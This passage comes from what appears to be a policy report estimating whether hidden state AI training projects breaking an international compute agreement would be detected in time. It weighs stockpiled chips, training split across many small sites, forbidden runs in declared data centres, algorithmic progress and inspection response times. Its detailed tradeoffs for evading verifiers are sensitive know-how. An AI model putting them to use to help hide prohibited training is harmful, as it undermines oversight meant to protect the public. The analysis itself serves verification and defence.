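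Interviews might eventually become more reliable too. Mulligan cites a 2025 system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy by analyzing their faces, though he expects it to do worse outside the laboratory. Even at 98 percent, it would wrongly flag about 20 of every 1,000 honest employees if it misjudged liars and truth-tellers at the same rate. Inspectors could use it to choose whom to question again, but a government would be unlikely to accept its results as proof of a violation.

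### How much human sources might add

A reasonable guess is that human sources have a 10 to 30 percent chance of revealing a project that 1,000 people know about for two years. Grimes's rates give 1 to 35 percent. The historical programs suggest 32 percent, or 17 percent if the two hypothetical undetected programs are included, but both figures include some detection by satellites and other methods. If a few hundred people can finish the project in six months, the chance is probably below 5 percent unless a foreign agent is already among them.

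In the worked example, the other methods detect 60 percent of projects by the end of the training run. An independent 20 percent chance of detection through human sources would raise that to 68 percent. The real gain is probably smaller, because a state that chooses its staff carefully is also likely to hide its purchases and buildings carefully.

A larger historical sample would narrow the guess considerably. Researchers could use declassified archives to record how many people knew about each secret program, how long it lasted, and when any foreign service first received a credible report from a human source. The date of that report matters more than the date of public exposure, which can come years later. The sample should include programs that foreign services discovered early as well as those that governments later confessed to.

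Records covering 100,000 person-years would be enough to distinguish Grimes's lowest leak rate from his highest, since the lowest would produce less than one leak on average and the highest about 25. Measuring a rate as low as four per million with any precision would be much harder, because at that rate there is only one leak, on average, in almost 250,000 person-years.

AI companies could supply more recent evidence. They know when each of their secret projects started and how many employees knew about it, and they could compare those records with the date of the first accurate press report. Their employees face dismissal or a lawsuit rather than prison, so leaks would probably be more common than in a state project. But the comparison would cover the same kind of researchers that a hidden project would employ, and it would show how much telling fewer people reduces the risk of a leak.

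## Whether a project must pass through every stage

The case for a high cumulative chance of detection assumes that a state acquires chips, builds a site, powers it and runs it while a verifier is watching. A state could avoid part of that sequence if it already owned the chips and the building when monitoring began. It could also spread the work over many small sites, or do it inside a declared data center. Better algorithms may also shrink the whole project, which would weaken the evidence at every stage.

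### Chips and buildings already in place

In the invented five-stage example, the verifier detects 66 percent of projects by the end of the training run. If a project skips acquisition and construction, only its power supply and running machines can reveal it in time, and the share detected falls to 40 percent.

In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett (2026) warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips in advance to keep some unmonitored computing power. The AI Futures Project's median estimate of 1.5 million diverted chips assumes this kind of head start. Barnett adds that states might have many chips in sensitive military data centers and refuse to let anyone track them.

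Even a stage that took place before the agreement can leave evidence. Sellers, shippers and customs offices keep records, often outside the country that bought the chips, and archived satellite images can show when a building appeared. Brokers and builders can still describe their work, and some may have since moved abroad.

Suppose a search through old evidence is half as likely to succeed as watching each stage as it happens. The chance of detection is then 10 percent during acquisition and 15 percent during construction, and the overall chance by the end of the training run is 54 percent. The search recovers about half of the detection chance the verifier lost. Both the search and the training run can start on the day the agreement takes effect, so the search may have no head start.

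Old records help least with smuggled chips. Barnett points out that these may have no formal paperwork, so neither financial intelligence nor supply-chain records would lead to them.

A government that has declared every chip must still convince its rivals that it kept none back, and a rival that wasn't watching in earlier years has only old evidence to judge by. If the government also refuses access to its military sites, it may look much like a government that is hiding chips.

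### One project on many sites

Suppose a single large site has a chance *P* of detection. If a state divides the project among *n* smaller sites, each with an independent chance *p*, the verifier is less likely to find any of them only if

*p* < 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*).

If the large site has a 50 percent chance of detection, using ten smaller sites instead lowers the overall chance only if each site's chance is below about 6.7 percent. For a hundred sites, each site's chance must be below 0.7 percent.

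Ten undisguised sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each probably couldn't meet that condition, because satellites can find most sites of that size. Ten sites of 1,000 each might, at least against satellites. Smaller sites may not reduce the risk of detection through the people involved nearly as much, since ten sites still need ten groups of technicians.

Detections at different sites are unlikely to be independent, since the same organization would run them all. Suppose that half of all projects are careful, with a 1 percent chance of detection at each site, and half are careless, with a 12.4 percent chance. The average chance per site is still 6.7 percent, but the chance of finding at least one of ten sites falls from 50 to 41 percent.

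However, discovering one site may expose the others. The sites have to exchange data, and they may share suppliers, staff and paperwork. If every discovery exposed the whole network, the 6.7 percent figure would apply. If only half did, ten sites, each with a 6.7 percent chance of discovery, would have a 29 percent risk of exposing the whole project. The state would then do worse than with one large site only if the chance of discovery at each site exceeded 13.4 percent.

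### What training across small sites would take

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) built a simulator to estimate how well such a network could train a model. Rahman assumes that every site uses an ordinary internet connection, runs for up to 740 days, and stays within the 16 H100-equivalents that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored.

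Each site, or small group of sites, trains its own copy of the model for several steps, then the network averages the changes. This needs far less communication than normal training, but it wastes computation because the copies diverge between rounds of averaging. The waste grows with the number of copies. Rahman's cheapest configurations waste about 20 percent of their computation on a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and 63 percent on one of 10²⁵. At 10²⁵, the network costs roughly three times as much as a single cluster.

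Small sites also have little memory, which limits the size of the model. Developers can keep training a small model on more data, but with diminishing returns. Rahman estimates that a distributed run of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model about as good as an efficient run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a single site.

The table gives Rahman's estimates of the number of sites and hardware costs. The last column is a separate calculation that assumes a 1 percent yearly detection rate at each site for 740 days. That rate is invented, since nobody has measured it.

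| Training run | Sites | Hardware cost | Chance of finding at least one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 4% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 50% |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 87% |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | more than 99% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | more than 99% |

Splitting a project across sites looks much more promising for a small breach than for a large one. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the state would have at least a 50% chance of keeping every site secret only if the verifier found fewer than about one in 14,000 sites each year.

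A shorter run does little to help a violator avoid detection. Rahman notes that the cumulative chance of detection grows with the length of the run, which gives a violator a reason to finish sooner. But a network that finished in six months instead of two years would need about four times as many sites to do the same computation. If each site had the same yearly risk of detection, the total risk would hardly change.

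MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an April preview of this research, argues that such a network is "highly unlikely" to stay secret because the initial search for existing chips would leave few to hide, some technicians would talk, and inspectors at one site might find evidence leading to the others. However, the argument about technicians assumes tens of thousands of sites. Rahman's paper, published in May, has 4,706 sites for its largest run but only two for a run that reaches the draft agreement's ban threshold, and two sites would need few technicians.

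The paper is also more cautious about detecting projects run by states. It rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private developers but low against governments, because a foreign program can't easily reach people inside a state's operation. Chip registries and short-notice inspections get a medium rating against states, and no measure gets a higher one. Monitoring internet traffic rates very low against everyone. Rahman also warns that investigators who find one site may be unable to prove that it belongs to a network. Since some training methods can continue after losing a site, the paper recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time rather than one by one.

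In response, MIRI has changed its draft agreement so that an unregistered cluster must stay below a limit on memory as well as speed. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by about 50 percent, while according to the preview it would nearly double the cost of frontier-scale training. In both estimates the violator would need about five times as many sites, which matters more for detection than the added cost. At the invented rate of 1 percent per site, this would raise the chance of finding at least one of the 10²⁵ FLOP run's sites from 50 to 97 percent.

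### How far such training has got

All of these figures go well beyond what anyone has publicly demonstrated. According to Rahman, the largest published run of this kind is Covenant-72B, which used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The simulator's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and Rahman extends them to up to 250 times that number. Rahman is confident that distributed training can cross the proposed limits, but describes the exact figures as very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP.

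Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the largest models trained this way had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on that gap lasting. The gap offers less protection under a strict agreement, since one such model, Covenant-72B, used almost half the computation at which Scher and colleagues' ban begins. The largest active network has an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported in the newsletter Import AI (2026). At that speed, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 13 days, but 10²⁷ would take 35 years.

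Developers might spread training across a few very large sites to get around power shortages, but this would not help them hide a project. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10 GW network that could carry out a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. Rahman's account of the same proposal gives the network 23 data centers, which would average more than 400 MW each.

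*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic about the long run, arguing that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. It also cites a critic, Mueller, who thinks that governing AI computing as a general capability would require total control of distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. Rahman's results suggest that small runs would be the first to become harder to detect. A network of several thousand sites still has to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips, and a registry could show that those chips are missing even if nobody finds any of the sites.

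### Forbidden work in a declared data center

A state could also train a forbidden model on chips it has declared. The purchase, building and power supply would be legal, so the verifier would learn nothing new from those stages. In the five-stage example, the only chance of detection before the run ended would be the 20 percent chance during operation.

That 20 percent was meant for a hidden site, though. At a declared site, the verifier knows where the chips are and can install its own instruments. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter outside the operator's control. The meter detected at least 87 percent of even the best-hidden training runs within a day. In tests on a very small model, hiding a run that well took 93 to 267 percent more computation.

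If monitoring fails to reassure other governments, they can demand stricter measures. Barnett mentions full access to everything the chips are doing or, as a last resort, switching the chips off and letting inspectors confirm it. Switching them off would be effective, but the state would also lose the legal uses of its chips.

Military data centers are harder to monitor. A state may admit that one exists but keep inspectors out, so the verifier doesn't know what happens inside. A government that refuses inspectors might accept a power meter on an incoming cable, but nobody has negotiated such an arrangement.

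A project that uses both hidden and declared sites can also create more opportunities for detection. Scher expects that violators with small secret data centers would want to use monitored clusters too, because most of the computing power is there. He suggests reviewing declared training runs for new methods, because a method that no declared laboratory had developed might be a sign of research elsewhere.

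### When every stage shrinks

As algorithms improve, a project needs fewer chips, a smaller building, less power and fewer repairs to reach a given capability. If the detection rate at every stage fell in proportion to the project's size, a project one-tenth as large would have a 10 percent chance of detection by the end of the run instead of 66 percent. That would be worse for the verifier than if the full-size project had skipped acquisition and construction. Some rates would probably fall less, since a project with a tenth of the chips may still need most of its researchers.

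As algorithms improve, a model the agreement was meant to prevent may eventually take fewer FLOP to train than the limit. The verifier would then have to enforce a lower limit, which means looking for smaller sites. Better algorithms don't make the original limit easier to break, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP still requires the same amount of computation.

Estimates of how fast this happens vary. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall, based on models released up to 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a yearly factor of about 3.5, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two to six.

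Some newer estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted a line for each score to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with the least computation. The median line implied that the computation needed falls sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average implied sixtyfold. Its forecast for the following year is about twentyfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

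The table shows how long a hundredfold fall would take at these rates. Such a fall would shrink a project from 100,000 H100-equivalents, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider hard to hide, to 1,000, which is too small for satellites to be much help in finding it.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 4.2 years |
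| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 times | 3.7 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6 times | 2.6–6.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 times (2–50) | 2 years (1.2–6.6) |
| MIRI | 20 times (2–200) | 1.5 years (0.9–6.6) |

None of these numbers is reliable. Developers often don't disclose how much computation they used, and tests of capability quickly become too easy to be useful. With so few data points, a fitted line can give absurd results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that one of its own methods, used carelessly, could yield an estimate of a 5¹²-fold (about 240-million-fold) improvement per year.

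A hidden project might also benefit less from algorithmic progress than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 may come from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. A project that stays small would miss some of this benefit, and an agreement that stopped runs from growing might slow progress for everyone.

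That argument has weaknesses too. It relies on experiments that used no more than 10¹⁸ FLOP and extends their results to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is probably the reason. Some of that data comes from stronger models. In one early example, a small model kept 97 percent of a larger one's capabilities after training with 3 percent of the computation. A hidden project could catch up with existing models this way but not overtake them, because it would have no stronger model to learn from.

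Governments could try to slow algorithmic progress, and Barnett thinks they would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Rahman's simulations assume that a strict agreement would reduce software progress to 50 percent a year. At that rate, a hundredfold fall in the compute needed would take about 11 years. But enforcing such restrictions means tracking researchers, and a state that bars inspectors from its military data centers may also bar them from its secret laboratories. Barnett also considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, but an inability to track existing chips only difficult to reverse.

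### Finding out how many stages remain

How many stages a project still has to pass through depends on what existed before monitoring began. The most useful measurement is therefore an early inventory of large data centers, alongside the list of chip serial numbers proposed earlier.

An experiment could show how useful old evidence is. Auditors would get sales records and archived images for a region, but no recent images, and try to find data centers finished at least three years earlier. Another team would search the same region with current images. If the auditors found half as many sites as the other team, the 54 percent in the earlier example would be about right.

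For projects split across several sites, no one has measured the chance that finding one site leads to the others. To estimate it, cooperating companies could run small networks of sites while investigators, told about one site in each, tried to trace the rest. If the investigators succeeded in 10 of 20 trials, the true chance would probably be between 27 and 73 percent. The trials wouldn't show how well a government could keep its sites separate, but they would replace a guess with a measurement. Larger public training runs across many sites would also show whether Rahman's efficiency estimates hold with hundreds of copies of a model.

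Somebody needs to test power meters on real clusters at declared sites. Kimpson and colleagues plan to do this but don't yet have the hardware.

A controlled test of algorithmic progress would be more useful than another trend fitted to public data. Each year, researchers could train models to the same fixed level of capability using the best methods available and record how much computation they used. They should test two or more levels, to check whether small runs gain less than large ones. They should also train with and without data from stronger models, because a project trying to surpass existing models would have no such data.

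## Whether detection comes before the training run ends

A verifier that finds a hidden site after the state has its model can prove the violation but can't prevent it. To prevent it, the verifier must notice the project, confirm it and stop it before the project finishes. Simple arithmetic gives a fair estimate of how long a training run takes, but how long the verifier needs depends on detection rates that nobody has measured and on how fast governments act.

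### How long a run takes

The length of a training run is

*T* = *F* / (*N* × *s* × *u*),

where *F* is the total number of operations in FLOP, *N* the number of chips, *s* the peak speed of each chip, and *u* the utilization, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. An H100's peak is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. A utilization of 40 percent is typical for a large run, and Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for its largest Llama 3 model. For that model's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,384 H100s, the formula gives 68 days. This fits Meta's fault records, which cover 54 days of the run.

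At 40 percent utilization, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 146 days on 100,000 H100s and about four years on 10,000. A run of this size is 500 times the ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues and half the highest ceiling in any of the proposals.

Both figures could be wrong by a factor of two or three. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that 27 million H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, or 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each. That is more than an H100's 16-bit peak, so the estimate presumably assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast. At 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 100,000 H100s would finish in 45 days. Hardware faults would lengthen the run. If the cluster made progress only 44 percent of the time, the lowest figure mentioned earlier for a cluster this large, the 146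 days would become 11 months.

A four-year run is also unlikely if the state wants a certain capability rather than a certain number of FLOP. Suppose the computation needed for that capability falls threefold each year and the project can copy the improvements. If a project with 10,000 H100s waited 16 months before starting, it would need less than a quarter of the computation. Its run would take 11 months, and it would finish 21 months sooner than if it had started at once.

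If the computation needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, any run longer than 1/ln *g* years would have finished sooner by starting later. This limit is 11 months for a threefold yearly fall and five months for a tenfold one. At the 50 percent yearly progress that Rahman assumed under a strict agreement, it is two and a half years. A verifier therefore shouldn't count on a small project spending four years in continuous training, though the project would still have to hide its chips and staff while it waited.

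### Large and fast or small and slow

A large cluster is easier to notice but has to stay hidden for less time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detection rate is 0.5 per year for the cluster of 100,000 H100s and 0.1 per year for the one with 10,000. The large cluster then has a 1 − *e*^(−0.5 × 0.4) = 18 percent chance of detection during its 146-day run, and the small one has a 1 − *e*^(−0.1 × 4) = 33 percent chance during its four-year run.

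The small cluster is more likely to be detected before it finishes because its run takes ten times as long, while its detection rate is only five times lower. If the detection rate is proportional to *N*ᵃ, where *N* is the size of the cluster, the total risk during the run is proportional to *N*ᵃ⁻¹. A larger cluster therefore lowers the violator's risk when *a* is less than one, as in this example, where it is 0.7, and raises it when *a* is more than one.

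Nobody knows the true value of *a*, and it probably differs between methods of detection. Near 10,000 H100-equivalents, it may be well above one for satellites but is probably below one for staff and spies. The invented rates would fit a case where staff and spies contribute 0.1 per year at either size, and satellites add 0.4 for the large site and nothing for the small one. Even then, avoiding satellite detection doesn't offset the risk from the small project's extra years. It would do so only if staff and spies exposed the small project at a rate below 0.05 per year.

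Counting the time spent preparing the site can reverse the result. If the large site took two years to build and the small one nine months, and the same detection rates applied during construction and training, the chance of detection by the end of the run would be 70 percent for the large project and 38 percent for the small one. A state starting from nothing would therefore have reason to build a small site, while one that already had a large site would have reason to use all of it and finish quickly.

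### How much warning the verifier needs

If confirming and stopping a violation takes a time *R*, the verifier's first suspicion is timely only if it comes at least *R* before the run ends. If *R* is six months, a suspicion that first arises during a 146-day run comes too late. In the five-stage example, only detection during chip acquisition, construction or power provisioning can then be timely, so the chance of timely detection is 58 percent instead of 66. That figure includes suspicions in the last five weeks before the run, which would also come too late. Excluding them would lower it to 57 percent if power provisioning took a year.

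The same six-month response time reduces a slow project's risk of timely detection much less. The four-year project still has a 30 percent chance of timely detection during its run, compared with 33 percent if the response were instant. The table shows how late the first suspicion could come in a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and still leave time to respond.

| H100s | Length of run | Latest useful suspicion if the response takes two weeks | Latest useful suspicion if it takes six months |
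|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 years | Two weeks before the end | Three and a half years into the run |
| 50,000 | 293 days | Day 279 | Day 110 |
| 100,000 | 146 days | Day 132 | Five weeks before the run starts |
| 500,000 | 29 days | Day 15 | Five months before the run starts |

Two of the nuclear cases described earlier took about six months each. An exile group named Natanz in August 2002, and international inspectors first saw it in February 2003. Israel obtained its photographs of Al Kibar around March 2007 and bombed the reactor that September. Neither Iran nor Syria had agreed in advance to admit inspectors on short notice, which a treaty could require.

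Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can give as little as 12 hours' notice before arriving in the country. They must get access within 108 hours of arrival and finish within another 84, unless the inspected state agrees to an extension. That adds up to eight and a half days. But the timetable is untested, and a government with something to hide might not keep to it. After the inspectors report, other governments must still decide what to do.

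Analysts have to measure the response time from the event they call detection. If an estimate gives the chance that an inspector will count undeclared chips, most of the delay has passed by then, and subtracting another six months would double-count it. If the estimate gives the chance that satellite analysts will mark a building as suspicious, the whole delay is still to come.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

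The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) standard safeguards agreement, from the early 1970s, calls for the "timely detection" of a diversion of nuclear material but doesn't define "timely". Later in the decade, an advisory group of safeguards experts recommended figures for how quickly the agency should detect a diversion.

The detection goal was based on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The two were supposed to be of the same order of magnitude.

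| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either, not yet used in a reactor | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything it needs except the nuclear material. A similar assumption is sensible for AI, because a verifier that assumes the violator must first build a data center will set its deadline too late if the data center already exists.

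The goals can allow more time than conversion takes. A state with plutonium metal could have its bomb parts about three weeks before a monthly inspection found the metal missing. The goals also leave no time for a response, because inspectors can meet them by discovering a diversion just as the conversion is ending, when other governments can no longer prevent the state from making the parts.

For AI, the equivalent of the conversion time is the length of the shortest training run that would violate the agreement, plus the time needed to install the chips. The detection goal should be that total minus the response time. Suppose a state removes 100,000 H100s from a declared data center and needs a month to install them in a building that is ready for them. The run for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would end about 176 days after the chips left. If the response takes two weeks, the verifier has 162 days to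 notice the loss, so counting the chips every five months would be enough. If the response takes six months, it would come about a week after the run ended, even if the verifier noticed the loss on the first day.

No schedule of visits can reliably catch a run in time if the compute limit is low and the cluster is large. The same chips need about seven hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so stopping such a run in a declared data center would require continuous monitoring instruments and a way to cut the power immediately. The simulated power meter described earlier took up to a day, which could be too slow.

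The IAEA's goals also apply to material that a state has declared, and a verifier cannot schedule checks on a building it doesn't know about. For a hidden site, the detection period can start when chips go missing, but only if the verifier had already counted them.

### What counts as finishing

A training run can take the project past a FLOP limit without producing a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and they set their limit low for that reason. A project that has passed 10²⁴ FLOP could still be years from the superintelligence that their agreement is meant to prevent.

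The AI Futures Project counts a project as finished when it reaches superintelligence, which gives the verifier far more time to detect it. In one branch of the team's scenario, the Chinese project has only 500,000 H100-equivalents for experiments, so the team expects it to advance very slowly.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* worked out the resulting dates. As the reader understood the branch, the hidden project reaches "top-expert-dominating" AI, which outperforms the best human experts, in about 2043, and superintelligence in about 2044. The team's reply didn't dispute these dates. The pause takes full effect in early 2030, so the hidden project would need 13 or 14 years, whereas superintelligence arrives in 2031 in the scenario's unrestrained race. The scenario also has lie detectors by 2037, which the project would have to evade for six or seven years.

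How much a shortage of chips slows research is the central number. The AI Futures Project's best guess, a sixfold slowdown for a tenfold cut, has an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. If every further tenfold cut has the same effect, a project needs

*D* × (*C*₀ / *C*)^*b* years,

where *D* is the time an unrestrained effort with *C*₀ chips would need, *C* is the number of chips the hidden project has, and *b* is log₁₀ 6, or about 0.78. The table takes *D* as one year and *C*₀ as the scenario's 100 million H100-equivalents for declared research, and assumes that the project gets no help from anyone else's research.

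| Hidden H100-equivalents | If a tenfold cut means 3.5 times slower | 6 times slower | 8 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 18 years | 62 years | 120 years |
| 1.5 million | 10 years | 26 years | 44 years |
| 3 million | 7 years | 15 years | 24 years |

This is much cruder than the team's own model, but it is a useful check on the published figures. The bottom row fits Astral Codex Ten's account, in which a project with 1.5 percent of the world's chips needs "somewhere north of a decade." The top row fits the reader's 13 or 14 years only near the low end of the interval. With a sixth of the chips, the smaller project should take about four times as long as the larger one, yet the two published figures are close together, so chips alone can't easily explain both.

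### Leaked algorithms

Copied research could explain the difference. Suppose declared laboratories take from 2030 to 2040 to make the progress that an unrestrained race would make in one year, so they make 10 percent of it each year. In the middle column of the table, a hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents makes 1.6 percent of that progress a year through its own research. If it can also copy half of what the declared laboratories achieve, it makes 6.6 percent a year and finishes in 15 years, with three-quarters of its progress coming from other people's work. Tripling its chips would shorten this only to 11 years, whereas copying everything instead would shorten it to less than nine.

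Half may be too high, since Plan A holds back algorithms and relies on adding chips. The AI Futures Project also wants research on how to encourage algorithms that work well only at large scale, which would help only legal projects. One commenter on the scenario thought about 90 percent of algorithmic progress already depends on scale. If that means a hidden project could copy only a tenth of declared progress, it would need 38 years.

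The project might instead use an algorithm that needs far less computation than today's. A reader pointed out that 1.5 million diverted H100-equivalents, the median estimate, can perform at least 1.5 million petaFLOP per second (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations). He estimated that a human brain needs about one petaFLOP per second. He imagined the project simulating a brain at 100 times normal speed, giving it 25 years of upbringing in three months. The AI Futures Project team replied by citing Plan A's limits on algorithms.

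The figure for the brain is very uncertain, and nobody knows how to build such a simulation. But the estimate of a decade or more assumes that no discovery of this kind reaches the hidden project.

### The starting level

The reader who asked about the dates also wondered why the hidden project starts so far behind. He argued that China would surely refuse a pause that left it with models a year older than America's, and that once AI at the level of top experts is in ordinary use around the world, the project would seem to have only "the last mile" left to cover.

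Every time in the table would be shorter if the hidden project started with more advanced AI. If an unrestrained effort could turn that AI into superintelligence in three months rather than a year, the 62 years would become 15, before counting any leaks. The AI Futures Project team agrees that timing matters, and one member wrote that hidden projects are much more worrying if the agreement begins deep in an intelligence explosion. He thought the prospects were very good if it begins a year before AI can automate coding, as in the scenario, and better still if it begins earlier.

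There may not be much time to begin that early. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of AI research at the end of 2028. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates run from 2028 to 2033, and expect that substantially superhuman AI could follow within months or a few years. An agreement that took five years to negotiate could easily come too late for the slow projects that Plan A describes.

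Theft could also move the project's starting point long after the agreement began. The project might steal the weights of a declared model, or train its own model to imitate a better one's answers. The AI Futures Project treats both as unsettled. In its scenario, the participating countries quickly become confident that they can prevent theft, and they resume scaling in January 2030. If they weren't confident, they could stay paused until they were, but the plan depends on them eventually agreeing on whether theft is possible. The AI Futures Project also calls for better ways to limit what imitation can achieve.

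According to the summary accompanying his interview, Kokotajlo claims that a project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the declared ones. That seems right while the declared projects are advancing. But Plan A stops them at top-expert level in the mid-2030s and allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has worked out how to make superintelligence safe. Even a slow project can catch up during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the more the world has to rely on finding the project rather than on its being slow.

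A total shutdown has a similar weakness. In a reply about a world without a chip industry, an AI Futures Project team member imagined a hidden project with 100,000 chips that made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient between 2030 and 2040. The project would then be a few years from automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow within a few more years. This scenario, an illustration rather than a forecast, covers roughly 15 years of work with a fifth of the chips in the Plan A branch, so it depends on much faster progress per chip than the middle column of the table allows.

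The project might also succeed without superintelligence. The AI Futures Project notes that if the two countries agreed to limit AI superweapons, one of them could gain a military advantage by developing them in secret. A model that finds weaknesses in an enemy's military networks could be worth having after a single training run, so a project with that aim would have to be detected within 146 days rather than 14 years.

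### Which assumptions matter most

The five-stage example shows how much each assumption changes the answer for a single run. The starting case is a new site with 100,000 H100s, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a response time of six months. Each row changes only the assumptions listed in it. If a project has a tenth as many chips, its detection rate is a tenth as high at every stage.

| Change | Chance of timely detection |
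|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| Response takes two weeks | 66% |
| Response takes a year | 50% |
| Half of projects are well hidden and half careless | 49% |
| A tenth as many chips, same FLOP, four-year run | 25% |
| Chips and building in place beforehand | 25% |
| A tenth as many chips and a tenth of the FLOP | 8% |
| Chips, building and power in place beforehand | 0% |

Project size and a head start change the chance of detection before training ends the most. Dependence between stages lowers that chance by nine percentage points, and doubling the response time lowers it by eight. The chances assigned to each stage are invented, but the reason for this ranking doesn't depend much on them. A head start removes whole stages, and a smaller project is harder to find at every stage, while a slow response affects only the last few months.

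Response time matters more when the state has everything in place beforehand. A verifier that needs six months to respond then has no chance of detecting the project before training ends, while one that needs two weeks has an 18 percent chance. Fast inspections are therefore most valuable at the beginning of an agreement, when undeclared sites that predate it are the main worry.

The order is different for a project that needs 14 years to reach superintelligence. With a 20 percent chance of detection each year and a six-month response, timely detection is 95 percent likely. A two-year response would lower this only to 93 percent. Other changes would lower the original 95 percent further. If half of projects face a 5 percent yearly risk of detection and half face 35 percent, the chance of timely detection falls to 75 percent. Leaks that cut the project to seven years would lower it to 77 percent,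 and a stolen top-expert model that cut it to two years would lower it to 28 percent. Confidence that a slow project would be detected in time therefore depends mainly on the project staying slow, which in turn depends on the security of the best declared models.

### What would settle it

The AI Futures Project says that most of its uncertainty about the effect of less computing comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. It also wants to know how much software progress would slow if researchers couldn't run large experiments. Companies could measure that slowdown by giving similar research teams the same problem and different amounts of computing, say the full amount, a tenth and a hundredth. If the second tenfold cut slowed progress about as much as the first, the formula used above would have some support. If it slowed progress much less, a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents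 could be several times faster than the estimate in the middle column. The teams would have to work without seeing one another's results, so that the test measured a hidden project's own speed separately from its gains from copying.

A second experiment could measure how much a small team gains from copying a large laboratory's model. The team would try to reproduce a year of the laboratory's progress, first from its publications alone and then with access to its model's answers as well. The difference would show whether copying models deserves as much attention as published algorithms.

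Governments could measure their response times with drills. Organizers would give a verifier a realistic tip about a cooperating data center and record how long it took to request an inspection, get inside, count the chips and agree on a report. The drill should continue until officials decide what to do, since that may well take longer than the inspection. If it took 60 days to get from tip to decision, a first suspicion could be useful only in the first 86 days of a 146-day run, less the time needed to shut the site down.
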